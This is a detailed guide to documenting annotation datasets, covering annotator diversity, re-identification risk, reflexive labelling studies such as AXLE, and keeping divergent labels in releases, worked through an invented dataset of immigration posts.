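Demographics predicted people's judgements best of the four types, but the category was broad and included statements such as "I'm an omnivore". The five similar comments were better predictors still, and about three quarters of them did not fit any of the four types. The sorting was rough and the study covers a single forum, but it suggests that people's reactions to similar cases predict their judgements better than descriptions of who they are.

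Curators could apply this by having every annotator label some of the same posts. In the invented dataset, 20 shared posts would require 4,000 labels, and users could then see how each annotator's labels differed from the rest. Curators can also ask annotators about relevant experience while they label, when a post may remind them of it.

### Why practitioners rarely plan for annotator diversity

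For *A hunt for the Snark*, Kapania, Taylor and Wang held 16 interviews and surveyed 44 people who work in AI. Most respondents accepted that annotators' diversity affects a dataset's quality, but few considered it when recruiting. According to a summary by Wang (2023), they often chose annotators by language or location and rarely by experience or expertise. Many believed their tasks had definite answers, or that training could make annotators objective.

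Practitioners also faced practical obstacles. Many hired through outside platforms and didn't know who did the work. Legal limits and privacy concerns made it hard to ask annotators about themselves, and short deadlines and tight budgets led practitioners to prioritise more labels over a more varied group of annotators. Some worried about the well-being of people labelling harmful content. Even the few who recruited for diversity struggled to decide which social categories mattered and to justify the cost.

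The sample was small, but the reasons are plausible and fit the unequal relations between clients and labelling companies that Miceli and colleagues observed. The attitude seems to have lasted, as Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) argue from a review of papers from seven conferences between 2020 and 2025 that machine learning still treats disagreement as noise.

Wang doubts that documentation alone will change this, and proposes that practitioners design the labelling with annotators. The curators of the invented dataset could at least ask annotators which questions about themselves they find relevant and which they find intrusive.

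### How ordinary facts identify a person

Re-identification means working out who an anonymous record belongs to, usually by combining ordinary facts. Suppose an employer knows that a Sikh woman in her sixties from a certain region worked on the invented dataset. If only one record fits, the employer can read all 125 of her judgements about immigration.

A common safeguard is k-anonymity, which requires every person in a release to share their combination of identifying attributes with at least k − 1 others. If k is 5, each person matches at least four others on those attributes.

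The invented dataset would fail this test badly if it listed 3 genders, 5 age bands, 10 regions and 6 religions for each person. These make 3 × 5 × 10 × 6 = 900 combinations for only 200 annotators. If every combination were equally likely, about 160 annotators would have one that nobody else shared. Real populations are concentrated in fewer combinations, so fewer people would be unique, but those who were would mostly belong to small minorities, who often have the most to fear from being identified.

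The curators could merge these categories into 3 genders, 3 age bands, 3 regions and 2 religious groups, which leaves 54 combinations with an average of 3.7 people in each. Even if every combination were equally likely, about five of the 200 annotators would still be unique, and about half would be in groups of fewer than five. The curators would have to drop a field or merge the categories further.

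k-anonymity also has limits. If all five people in a group say that they once lived in the country illegally, a reader learns this about each of them without knowing which record is whose. The labels can give people away too. Suppose that someone knows of two posts that an annotator labelled. Only five people labelled the first post, and there is only about an 8% chance that any of the other four also labelled the second.

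Labels may even reveal attributes that the curators left out. Andrews and colleagues trained software to distinguish the two largest nationalities in their data, American and Indian, by how individual annotators compared faces. Given one annotator from each, it could tell which was which about 86% to 88% of the time, so deleting the nationality column would not have fully hidden their nationality. These annotators had each made at least 200 judgements, and the method might work less well with 125 labels.

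### Comparing ways to release the details

Andrews and colleagues openly published each annotator's judgements with the person's age, gender identity, nationality and ancestry, replacing platform identifiers with random ones. The annotators had consented to this, and the researchers had assessed the privacy risks, though they reported no ethical review. Their charts of nationality and ancestry leave out groups of fewer than five, but the dataset links all four attributes to each random identifier.

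Annotators can withdraw at any time, and the researchers promise to stop hosting older versions that contain their information. But nobody can recall copies that others have already downloaded. Annotators therefore need to understand this risk before release, and ideally they could decline individual questions and still get the work.

| Release | What users can do | What it costs them |
|---|---|---|
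| Totals only | See who took part overall | They can't see how any group labelled |
| Totals with the curators' own group comparisons | See differences that the curators looked for | They can't investigate new questions |
| Broad categories for each person | Compare large groups | Small groups disappear into larger ones |
| Detailed records for approved users | Study groups and combinations | They have to apply, and may wait or be refused |
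| Detailed records with an opt-out | Study everyone who agreed | Missing answers may skew the results |

Publishing only totals protects annotators best but can make a dataset useless for studying disagreement. Sirotkina found that most political image datasets combine the ratings into one label or discard the individual records, so she could not train her model on them. Broad categories let users do more, but if the invented dataset merged all minority religions into "other", nobody could check how Muslim annotators read posts about Muslims.

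Controlled access can preserve this detail. Orlikowski et al. and Fleisig et al. both got their data by asking Kumar, whose team had collected it. This works as long as someone is there to answer requests, and it may exclude users without a university or company affiliation. An opt-out tends to lose data on the people most afraid of exposure, because they are the most likely to use it. In the 2023 sample, 8% of annotators had no usable answer for gender and 13% had none for education, mostly because they preferred not to say or had contradicted themselves.

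The curators of the invented dataset could publish totals for every question but only two facts about each annotator: whether they had ever applied for a visa, and which of three broad age bands they belong to. That makes six combinations, and the curators should check that each contains at least five people. They could share political views and other sensitive answers only with approved users. They should also tell annotators that someone who knows which posts an annotator labelled might still recognise that annotator.

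### When a language model supplies the labels

A language model has no nationality to report, but people chose it, wrote its instructions and accepted its answers. Even when curators know nothing about the people behind its training data, they can record:

- the exact model and version, the provider and the dates of use, since companies change the models they host;
- the full prompt, including examples and any persona, and who wrote it;
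- the settings, how many times the model labelled each item, and how the curators combined its answers and handled refusals;
- any data used for further training, with a description of the people who labelled it;
- which labels came from the model, who checked them, and how far they matched labels from relevant groups of people.

If the curators of the invented dataset asked one model for five labels per post, a majority vote would correct few mistakes. A model that misses a coded insult once will probably miss it again, whereas five different people might not all miss it. Documentation should describe the labels as coming from one model run five times, not from five annotators.

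Some researchers also ask a model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a Hispanic woman in her forties with a college degree. When Orlikowski et al. (2025) tried this without further training, adding attributes helped only sometimes. Llama 3 8B is far weaker than current models, so newer ones may imitate groups better. But no model can extract information about an individual that the four attributes don't contain.

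Sirotkina chose not to simulate viewers of political images with language models. She argues that the models have a default perspective that reflects their training data, that their imitations of groups vary in quality, and that few tests compare these imitations with people's real reactions to such images. She trained her classifier on people's ratings instead, and used Google's Gemini only to describe the images. Gemini's role is also worth recording, because its descriptions can influence the classifier's predictions even when people supplied every label.

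Henderson and colleagues warn against officials using models of annotators instead of consulting the people affected. Careless documentation would make that mistake easier. If the curators of the invented dataset ran one model under 200 personas, 30 of them immigrants, and recorded these as annotator demographics, a user searching for datasets with immigrant annotators would find this one, even though all 30 were simulated. The curators should mark every such label as simulated, describe the personas with the prompt, and report zero human annotators.

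## Asking annotators to reflect on their own position as they label

A recruitment form can record that an annotator has applied for a visa, but not whether that experience affected how they read a particular post. In the invented dataset of immigration posts, the form would give the same answer for all 125 of a person's labels, though the visa experience might matter for a post about detention and not for one about wages. Curators have to ask during labelling to find out which part of someone's background mattered for which item.

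*Label from Somewhere*, by Arzberger and colleagues, includes an example of what the form misses. A Black woman judged the fairness of two advertisements. She objected to the phrase "male-dominated executive team" in a secretary job ad and linked her objection to her gender. In a skincare ad, she objected to the suggestion that darker skin was inferior and linked this to her ethnicity. Her demographic record was the same both times, so a user with only that record would have had to guess which part of it mattered.

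### Reflexive annotating

Arzberger and colleagues use "reflexive annotating" to mean that annotators examine and disclose how their social position and experience influence their judgements. They built a web tool for this, adapted from a worksheet that qualitative researchers use to think about their own identities. Thirty crowdworkers used it in three stages:

1. They listed their ethnicity, gender and ability.
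2. They noted how each had helped or hindered them, for example at work or in education.
3. They rated the fairness of the two advertisements, then highlighted passages, tagged them with parts of their identity such as class or religion, and explained the connection.

Many workers wrote about their own experiences, but others imagined situations they hadn't faced. One man had never experienced discrimination in hiring but could easily picture how upset he would be. Some workers described what they were likely to miss. One woman said she tended to overlook the needs of disabled people, so a curator could ask someone else to check the relevant items.

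Another worker rated the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed that its demand for native English might exclude fluent bilingual people, so her rating no longer matched her view. Curators who ask for reflection after labelling should let annotators change their labels and should keep both versions.

Other reflections were hard to use. One worker highlighted "exclusive" in the skincare advertisement and wrote only "The use of the word exclusive", which could be praise or criticism. In an interview, another worker said she hadn't mentioned that she approved of a passage because she thought it was obvious.

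In five follow-up interviews, the researchers found that this reflection could be emotionally difficult. One man found it upsetting to remember his childhood experiences of fitting in. A white woman felt guilty about her advantages. Another woman was uncomfortable sharing personal details until she was reassured that the platform would not pass them on. Some workers wrote almost nothing, which the researchers interpret as a choice not to invest more effort or emotion. That is plausible, but workers may also give one-word answers because they are confused or in a hurry.

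The task took an average of 32 minutes for only two texts and paid £9 an hour. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether reflection changed anyone's ratings. The researchers also excluded two people who answered in Spanish because their answers could not be interpreted reliably, which shows that a tool for recording people's positions can still leave some people out.

### AXLE: a conversation before labelling

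In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed added a comparison group and moved the reflection to before the labelling, because they thought annotators would be less likely to draw on their own lives once they had settled into sorting posts into categories. They call their procedure AXLE, short for "Axis-guided eXperience ELicitation".

Annotators first describe their connection to the topic and read a vignette, a short story about a public dispute. For immigration, the dispute is over housing for undocumented migrants. Annotators then answer a language model's questions about their own experience, one at a time, for up to five turns. The model's instructions are to explore seven aspects of life, including language, class and disability, without naming them. If an answer is very short, it requests a specific memory instead of changing the subject. A model then turns the conversation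 into a first-person narrative, 174 words long on average. Annotators review this narrative and can reopen it while labelling.

For each post, annotators rated the harm, chose the group it targeted and explained their label in at least 50 words. They also rated how relevant their identity or experience felt. The control group did the same labelling without the vignette, conversation or narrative, and its introduction to the study did not mention lived experience. Afterwards, both groups saw posts that other people had labelled differently and wrote about what in their own background might explain the difference.

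The study had 104 annotators in the United States and Canada, 60 with AXLE and 44 without. There were 30 posts, ten each on immigration, religion and gender. Each person labelled the ten posts on one topic, which made 1,040 annotations. Half of each group had relevant experience, such as having migrated, according to the recruitment platform's records. The researchers generated the posts artificially and kept only those that could pass as ordinary opinion but a member of the targeted group might well read differently. One was "There's nothing wrong with wanting your hometown to stay recognizable."

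| Measure | Meaning | AXLE | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity resonance | How relevant annotators felt their identity or experience was, from 1 to 5 | 3.35 | 2.94 |
| Harm rating | From 1 (not harmful) to 5 (clearly harmful) | 3.12 | 2.78 |
| Entropy | How evenly the labels on a post spread over the five options, from 0 to about 2.32 bits | 2.05 | 1.88 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect | .066 | .111 |

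Annotators who went through AXLE found the posts more relevant to themselves and more harmful, and they disagreed with one another more. They chose "clearly harmful" for 17.3% of labels, compared with 9.5% in the control group. These effects are small. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one from the AXLE group would have the higher average harm rating about 62% of the time. If AXLE did nothing, chance would produce differences this large about 4% of the time for resonance and 3% for harm. That is fairly weak evidence for a study with two main measures.

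Agreement was close to chance in both groups, as expected for posts chosen to divide readers. For the same reason, the researchers regard their results as an upper limit on the effect AXLE would have on ordinary posts.

The annotators were also unevenly divided, with 56 of the 104 labelling posts about immigration and only 24 each labelling posts about religion and gender. The researchers were still adjusting the procedure while they collected the immigration labels. Agreement on immigration was slightly higher with AXLE (.096 against .082), so the overall fall came from religion and gender. Part of the entropy difference arises because entropy estimates tend to be too low in small groups, and the control group for immigration was much smaller. A standard correction removes about 0.02 of the 0.17-bit difference. The curators of the invented dataset would therefore have little reason to expect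 AXLE to increase disagreement about immigration.

The annotators' rationales changed more than their ratings. Two coders analysed 240 rationales written by 24 annotators. With AXLE, 51% cited the annotator's own position, such as a personal experience or familiarity with how people use a phrase, compared with 21% in the control group. The share that relied only on the literal wording fell from 41% to 13%.

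The change was largest among annotators whose platform records did not show the relevant experience. They cited some aspect of their lives in 48% of rationales with AXLE and 10% without it. This was often something the recruitment questions had not covered, such as class or regional upbringing for posts about gender. Having the relevant experience on record made no detectable difference to harm ratings.

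### Surfaced knowledge or obliging answers

Munir and colleagues believe that annotators don't draw on their own experience in ordinary labelling, and that AXLE brings it to mind. But a researcher who spends ten minutes asking annotators about their lives also hints at which answers would be welcome, and paid annotators may give those answers. Psychologists call this a demand effect.

*How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), a study of people who tagged misogyny in tweets, could support either explanation. It reports that most workers put the requester's expectations ahead of their own values. Such workers may well be holding back things they know, but they are also the people most likely to produce personal experience if the requester seems to want it. Díaz and colleagues noticed the same problem in their hypothetical toxicity project. They planned to encourage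 annotators to draw on lived experience by telling them to expect disagreement, but accepted that some would still "give answers they think we want".

Munir and colleagues' main argument against a demand effect is that annotators who were trying to please would have moved towards the same answer, whereas the ratings of AXLE annotators spread out. Their best evidence comes from the gender posts, where the average harm rating hardly moved (2.94 without AXLE, 2.88 with it) but entropy rose from 1.74 to 2.11 bits, so some people had become harsher and others milder. Several annotators also used their own position to justify a milder reading.

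This makes a simple push towards "harmful" less likely, but a demand effect could also make answers vary more if some people complied and others resisted. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combines 252 results from 52 studies that gave participants explicit hints about what the researchers expected. On average, the hints moved answers slightly in the expected direction, by 0.21 standard deviations, but the predicted effect in a new study ranged from a large shift in that direction to a moderate shift away from it.

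Recent experiments suggest that demand effects are usually small online. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) told some of their 2,252 participants what the researchers expected. In one experiment, people divided a dollar with a stranger. Telling them that the researchers expected generosity raised the share who believed this was the hypothesis from 14% to 57%, but the average gift rose only from 32 to 35 cents, a difference that could be due to chance. Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues conclude that demand effects in such studies are typically below 0.2 standard deviations. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, also judge the likely impact to be limited.

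By a rough conversion, AXLE raised harm ratings by about 0.45 standard deviations, which is more than a typical demand effect. But with so few annotators, the true effect could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.85. A five-turn conversation is also a much stronger hint about what the researchers expect than one sentence about a hypothesis.

The vignettes may be a bigger problem than the conversation. Munir and colleagues meant them to be neutral, but in the immigration vignette one side is "shouting" while the other hands out hot tea. In the religion vignette, one side posts "hostile reviews" of a bakery and the other queues to support it. In the more balanced gender vignette, both sides complain of discrimination. Harm ratings rose most for posts about religion, from 2.53 to 3.33, and not at all for posts about gender. Three vignettes are too few to prove anything, but one would expect this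 pattern if their wording influenced which views annotators considered harmful. A third group that read the vignette but skipped the conversation would help settle the question.

Until someone runs that test, the safest conclusion is that AXLE changes labels and the reasons people give for them. The new labels may not be any closer to what annotators "really" think.

### When people's accounts do not match how they read

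One immigrant in the AXLE study based their readings throughout on knowing how people use certain phrases. When asked at the end what in their background explained their differences from others, they credited their education, not their immigration. In *Label from Somewhere*, a woman wrote that a skincare advertisement might exclude people on lower incomes, but tagged the passage "gender". She also mentioned gendered beauty ideals, so the tag was not wrong, but anyone counting the tags would have missed her point about class.

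In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people who explain a judgement usually offer a plausible theory of its cause instead of observing the cause. On this view, their explanations are accurate when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. An annotator who has just discussed their childhood with a language model has a noticeable and plausible explanation for a label, whether or not their childhood affected it.

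More recent evidence is more favorable to introspection. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people choose between homes or films described by nine attributes, then say how much each attribute had mattered. Their answers matched their choices well, with average correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. They also judged the attributes' importance more accurately than observers who had seen all their choices.

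But these participants had a list of nine attributes in front of them, and nobody has such a list of the influences on their own life. Annotators can probably report which words in a post bothered them more reliably than which part of their past made those words bother them. So curators could ask about the words first, then about what the annotator knows that makes them read the words that way. They should also avoid correcting people's accounts. The immigrant who credited education may have been right, and an analyst who insisted that immigration was the real cause would be relying on a stereotype.

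The narrative that AXLE gives back to annotators is another source of error. Munir and colleagues checked 12 narratives against the conversations and found that five included content the conversations didn't support. Half the conversations had produced mostly short, general answers, so the model often had little detail to use. An annotator who rereads a polished account of their life may start to label in line with the model's version of it.

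Some annotators also cited their experience in a formulaic way. The researchers compared 12 annotators' rationales with their narratives, and two of the 12 ended all ten of their rationales with the same sentence. Leaving out these rationales and the few near-copies barely changes the share of rationales that cited the annotator's position, so formulaic answers don't explain the overall result. But in 44% of the 120 rationales, the coders could find no connection to the annotator's narrative.

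Munir and colleagues conclude that positionality is more like a state that a task can activate than a fixed attribute. That fits what annotators mentioned in their rationales, but their position can also influence a label without their mentioning it. Someone who has never heard "culturally enriched" used as a sneer will take the phrase literally, and may cite only the wording as their reason.

### When to add a reflection stage, and what it costs

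Asking annotators to reflect makes sense under descriptive instructions, where they give their own reading, but not under prescriptive ones, where they apply a written policy. Some researchers have instead used reflection to make labels more alike. *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (2023) cites work from 2019 that reduced biased judgements by making workers aware of their possible biases and asking them to imagine how others might answer. A curator who wants labels to be more alike would count AXLE's extra disagreement as a failure.

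The conversation takes less time than the written rationales. AXLE annotators spent a median of 18.6 minutes on everything apart from labelling, against 7.9 in the control group. At 18.6 minutes each, the invented dataset's 200 annotators would spend 62 hours. But annotators in both groups also spent over three minutes on each post, probably because of the 50-word rationales. At that pace, 25,000 labels would take about 1,370 hours, compared with 208 at 30 seconds each.

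The curators could instead test reflection on 40 posts that had split the original annotators three to two. They would recruit 80 new people, randomly assign half to a reflection stage, and have everyone label ten posts with reasons. Each post would get ten labels from each group. Based on session times in the AXLE study, this would take about 63 hours and cost roughly $950 at $15 an hour. Without the control group, the curators could not tell whether reflection had changed the labels.

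Munir and colleagues suggest that a platform could hold the conversation with each worker once per topic, then reuse the narrative for later tasks. This would save time, but it would also turn the narrative into another fixed profile, one that reveals much more than a demographic form. Several people in their study disclosed discrimination or insecure immigration status.

Before annotators accept the task, they need to know that the reflection questions will be personal and will come from a language model, which company will process the answers, and whether other annotators will see their rationales. As with demographic questions, they should be able to skip any or all of the reflection without losing pay. Curators should also pay for time spent reflecting and never reject work because a reflection is short, since doing so would push annotators to disclose more than they want to.

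Documentation should include the exact vignette, questions and model instructions, because changing them could change the labels. Munir and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use a stage like theirs to manufacture the labels they want, and users can't check for this if they don't know that the stage existed. The question about task wording in CrowdWorkSheets is a good place for a note such as this one, for the invented dataset:

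> We collected a second set of labels for forty posts, picked at random from those on which our annotators had split three to two. Eighty new annotators labelled ten posts each and gave reasons. Before labelling, half of them, chosen at random, read a story about a town meeting and answered a language model's questions about their own experience. This group called posts harmful 52% of the time, and the other group 44%. We don't know how much of the difference comes from their experience, the story, or guesses about what we wanted. Five people skipped the conversation with the model. We paid them in full and kept them in their group for this comparison. The "reflection" field shows which group each label came from. We ask users to keep these labels separate from the main set. We have published the story, the model's name and its instructions, but not the conversations.

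## Keeping divergent labels and the reasons for them

After the main labelling, the curators of the invented dataset have 25,000 individual labels on immigration posts. If they publish only a majority label for each post, users will see 5,000 labels but not who disagreed or why. How much information this loses depends on the annotators' instructions.

### One definition or each annotator's own reading

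In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of annotation instructions. Prescriptive instructions require annotators to apply one stated belief, while descriptive instructions ask for their own view. A company enforcing a content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying what different people find hateful needs descriptive ones. They consider neither kind better in general, but argue that dataset makers should openly choose one. Most, they say, have not chosen, and the resulting labels neither capture the range of people's views nor reflect one view consistently.

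They illustrated the difference by randomly dividing 60 annotators into three groups, who labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

| Group | Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Does the post meet the criteria for hate speech? Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
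| Control | The prescriptive question with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement annotators would reach by labelling at random in the same overall proportions. It is high when one label is much more common than the other. In the descriptive group it was about 67%, so 74% agreement was only a little better than chance: (0.739 − 0.674) / (1 − 0.674) = 0.20.

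The control group's result should worry many dataset makers, because its annotators had a definition to apply but disagreed about as much as people who had reported their own feelings. The posts that caused disagreement within each group didn't differ systematically either. The invented dataset has a similar problem. Its final definition of "harmful" covers polite proposals to deny people hospital treatment, but doesn't settle whether "culturally enriched" is an insult. The documentation should therefore say that the instructions were meant to be prescriptive but left many posts to the annotators' judgement.

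To interpret an agreement score, users also need to know whether the instructions were prescriptive or descriptive. Low agreement under prescriptive instructions means that annotators misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were inadequate, and the curators should fix the problem. Under descriptive instructions, it may only mean that people differ. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. They argue that high agreement is one sign that a measurement is reliable, meaning it can be repeated, but doesn't establish that it is valid, meaning it captures the intended concept.

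### Weak and strong perspectivism

*Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) describes a weak and a strong form of perspectivism. Weak perspectivists collect several labels per item because one person's judgement may be wrong or too narrow, but then reduce them to a single label. Strong perspectivists keep all the labels and use them to train and test models.

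*Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (Kellert, Kondury and colleagues, 2026) uses "weak perspectivism" for preserving the individual labels, which the original weak form doesn't require. A curator who writes only "we took a weak perspectivist approach" therefore leaves users unsure whether the individual labels still exist, so it is clearer to say what happened to them.

One strict version of the weak approach is to collect at least 12 labels per item and discard any item without a statistically significant majority. The curators of the invented dataset couldn't do this with only five annotators. Five annotators tossing coins would be unanimous one time in 16 (6.25%), so even a unanimous vote would miss the usual 5% threshold for significance.

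Training on annotators' divergent labels doesn't always produce better models. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in three Arabic dialects and had three native speakers of each dialect label its comments for sexism. Models made more errors on comments the annotators disagreed on. The researchers then trained some models on "soft labels", which give the share of annotators who chose each answer. These models matched the annotators better on contested comments and worse on unanimous ones, with little change in the overall score. A moderation team that mostly handles clear cases might reasonably prefer the majority label.

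Sirotkina warns that reducing labels to one on an evaluative task can hide legitimate disagreement and favour whichever group was largest among the annotators, and that keeping them all on a factual task can lead a modeller to mistake noise for differences in perspective.

### Whose labels the majority vote leaves out

In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz (2021) tested how well majority labels represent individual annotators. For three datasets, covering hate speech, sentiment and six emotions, they calculated each annotator's agreement with the majority on the items that annotator had labelled. If the majority labels represented everyone equally, these scores would be similar across annotators.

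Annotators varied widely in how often they agreed with the majority label. For disgust, 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority. About a third of the 1,481 people who labelled sentiment also had very low agreement with the majority. Agreement would probably have been even lower if each annotator's own label had not counted towards the majority.

Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that some of these annotators may just have been careless, so they also compared social groups in the sentiment data. White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority and Black annotators 0.37, a statistically significant difference, but the standard deviation within each group was about five times that gap. Differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant. The researchers left out groups with fewer than 50 annotators, so they did not assess the smallest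 minorities. The evidence that voting leaves out many individuals is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it leaves out particular groups.

Prabhakaran and colleagues describe four levels of detail that a release can have:

1. one aggregated label per item;
2. the share of annotators who chose each label;
3. every individual label, with an anonymous identifier for the annotator;
4. the same, with information about each annotator's background.

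They urge dataset makers to publish the third level, and the fourth when they can do so responsibly, given the risks to annotators' privacy. They also want makers to document how they recruited annotators and assigned them items.

The third level is useful even without the fourth. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) used anonymous identifiers to group annotators who tended to agree, in 40 datasets covering 18 languages. Models trained on the groups' labels outperformed models trained on the majority label. However, the paper scored the models against the majority label, so the result shows that individual labels help to predict the majority, not that minority views survive in the model.

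### One post with two "harmful" votes

Suppose that two of the five annotators in the invented dataset call the "culturally enriched" post harmful. The majority label is "not harmful" and the share of "harmful" votes is 40%. Entropy measures how evenly the votes divide:

H = −(0.4 × log₂ 0.4 + 0.6 × log₂ 0.6) ≈ 0.97 bits

With two possible labels, entropy ranges from 0 for a unanimous vote to 1 for an even split. With five annotators, a four-to-one vote gives 0.72, and a three-to-two vote is the most divided result possible.

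The share is a poor estimate of what a wider population would think. Even if the five annotators were a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 12% to 77%. Röttger and colleagues say that representing a population's beliefs about one item takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators.

Now suppose two of the five annotators are immigrants. Both "harmful" votes might come from them, or one might come from an immigrant and the other from someone else. The majority label, the 40% share and the entropy are the same in both cases, so readers of a release at the first or second level can't tell which one occurred.

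Random placement would produce the first pattern one time in ten, because there are ten ways to place two votes among five people and only one puts both votes on the two immigrants. A single post with this pattern therefore doesn't prove that immigrants recognise a sneer that others miss.

Many posts together could provide evidence. If 30 of the 200 annotators are immigrants and software assigned the posts at random, about 690 posts would have exactly two immigrants among their five annotators. Suppose 200 of those posts received exactly two "harmful" votes. If the votes were unrelated to immigrant status, both would come from the immigrants in about 20 of the 200 posts. If both came from the immigrants in 60, chance would be a poor explanation.

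Even then, two or three unusually strict immigrant annotators could account for much of the excess, because each person labelled 125 posts. A better test keeps each person's labels together and shuffles the "immigrant" tag among all 200 annotators thousands of times. If shuffled tags rarely produce a pattern as strong as the real one, the difference probably isn't due to a few individuals. Users can run this test only if the dataset includes individual labels, persistent annotator identifiers and a field that records the relevant experience.

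### How to tell error, ambiguity and perspective apart

Harvey and colleagues identify five sources of annotation problems: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and annotator identity. All five could divide the annotators of the invented dataset. Someone might misclick. A sarcastic post might support two readings, and a reply to a deleted message might be impossible to judge. Annotators might disagree about what counts as an insult, or only some of them might know how others use a phrase. These problems need different remedies, since new instructions won't help with a deleted message and added context won't change anyone's view of what counts as an insult.

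The simplest check for error is to show annotators some of the same items again. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Suppose that all the annotators of the invented dataset share the same view of every post but sometimes choose the wrong label by mistake. An error rate of about 15% would make them contradict themselves 25% of the time, and the labels on about 16% of posts would then split three to two without any real disagreement.

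This assumes slips are equally likely on every post, which is probably wrong. In *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026), experts sorted sentences written by vendors into categories and saw 111 of them twice. Depending on the expert, the two answers matched 71% to 90% of the time, and most changes were on complex sentences that fitted several categories. So a person who changes their answer may be undecided about a hard item rather than careless.

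Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, separate these influences statistically. In the simplest version of their model, the label that annotator *i* gives item *j* on occasion *t* is:

label = true label of *j* + difficulty of *j* + stable tendency of *i* + momentary noise

Difficulty affects everyone who labels the item, a stable tendency follows one person from item to item, and momentary noise comes from things like fatigue. A second version of the model lets each annotator have their own true label. The researchers offer a test of which version suits a task better. In a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, they found evidence of all the components they had proposed. But a good statistical fit doesn't show whether a stable tendency is a bias or a perspective, since that depends on the standard in the instructions.

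Rationales can help distinguish errors from legitimate disagreement. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) describes how four annotators produced the dataset that Chew and colleagues used. They labelled about 500 items and explained each label in a sentence, producing 1,933 label-explanation pairs. They then judged whether each explanation, including their own, plausibly supported its label. A label is probably an error if its own annotator no longer defends it, while a minority label that the others find reasonable is probably a legitimate reading. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) reports that the four also had different labelling habits. For example, one of them chose "neutral" most often.

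Changes in disagreement over time can reveal errors too. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) examines labels for political texts in Setswana, a southern African language. Annotators confused "negative" with "neutral" more than any other pair throughout the project, which fits the indirect way that speakers express criticism. In later batches, they also disagreed more about every other pair. The study attributes this to a failing process, including people labelling on "autopilot". To check for this, curators need to keep the date or batch of each label.

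A second round of labelling can be hard to interpret. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), the correlations between annotators' subjectivity scores for 250 texts were no stronger than about 0.24. When two of the annotators scored the texts again, the correlation between their scores rose to 0.68. Some of the original disagreement clearly wasn't stable. But the 250 texts included some with very large initial differences, and extreme scores tend to move towards the average on a second attempt anyway.

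Sometimes annotators have few stable differences in perspective to preserve. Kellert and colleagues had four students score answers that people in Ecuador and Peru gave to questions about COVID-19. Differences between the students accounted for only 1% of the variation in scores, compared with 34% for differences between the questions. The students were all from one university, so a more varied group might have differed more. The findings still depended on how much the students agreed, with urban respondents scoring better than rural ones on high-agreement questions and worse on medium-agreement questions. Kellert and colleagues go too far in concluding that strong perspectivism is statistically necessary for such tasks, because the high- and medium-agreement sets contained different questions and rural respondents may have known more about some of them.

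### What to put in the release

The main file should have one row for each time an annotator responded to a post. Here are the rows for the "enriched" post, supposing that annotators could skip a post and add an optional note:

| Annotator | Response | Seconds | Rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A014 | harmful | 41 | "On the forums I read, this word is a sneer." |
| A052 | harmful | 38 | "He means the opposite of what he says." |
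| A088 | not harmful | 22 | "Sounds like he enjoys the new restaurants." |
| A131 | not harmful | 6 | none given |
| A140 | skipped | 15 | "Could be sarcasm. There's no button for that." |
| A176 | not harmful | 30 | "Nasty, but it doesn't fit your definition." |

The three "not harmful" votes seem to have different explanations. A088 took the phrase literally, A176 saw the sneer but applied the definition strictly, and A131 may not have read the post. A user who wants to improve the definition will learn most from A176's vote, but a majority label would merge it with the other two.

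A140's skip needs its own code, because a missing answer is different from a "not harmful" vote. Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026), in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, found this problem in emotion labels for 1,677 passages of a Hemingway novel. One annotator named an emotion in 1,593 passages and another in only 184. A blank did not mean "no emotion", which had its own option on the form, but many of the second annotator's blanks could look like disagreement. In the invented dataset, the codes could distinguish skipped posts, withdrawn labels and answers lost to a technical fault.

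A complete release for the invented dataset would contain:

- a post file, with the text, the number of votes for each label and the aggregated label;
- a label file like the table above, which also gives the date, the version of the instructions and any quality warning;
- an annotator file, with the same anonymous identifiers and only the personal facts that are safe to publish;
- a text file, with the full instructions, the missing-value codes, the rules for excluding annotators and the rule for aggregating labels.

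Each annotator should have a random identifier that stays the same throughout the dataset, so that users can tell whether two votes came from the same person. Öhman and colleagues point out that vote shares show how often people chose each label but lose the patterns behind those choices, such as which annotators treat two categories as compatible.

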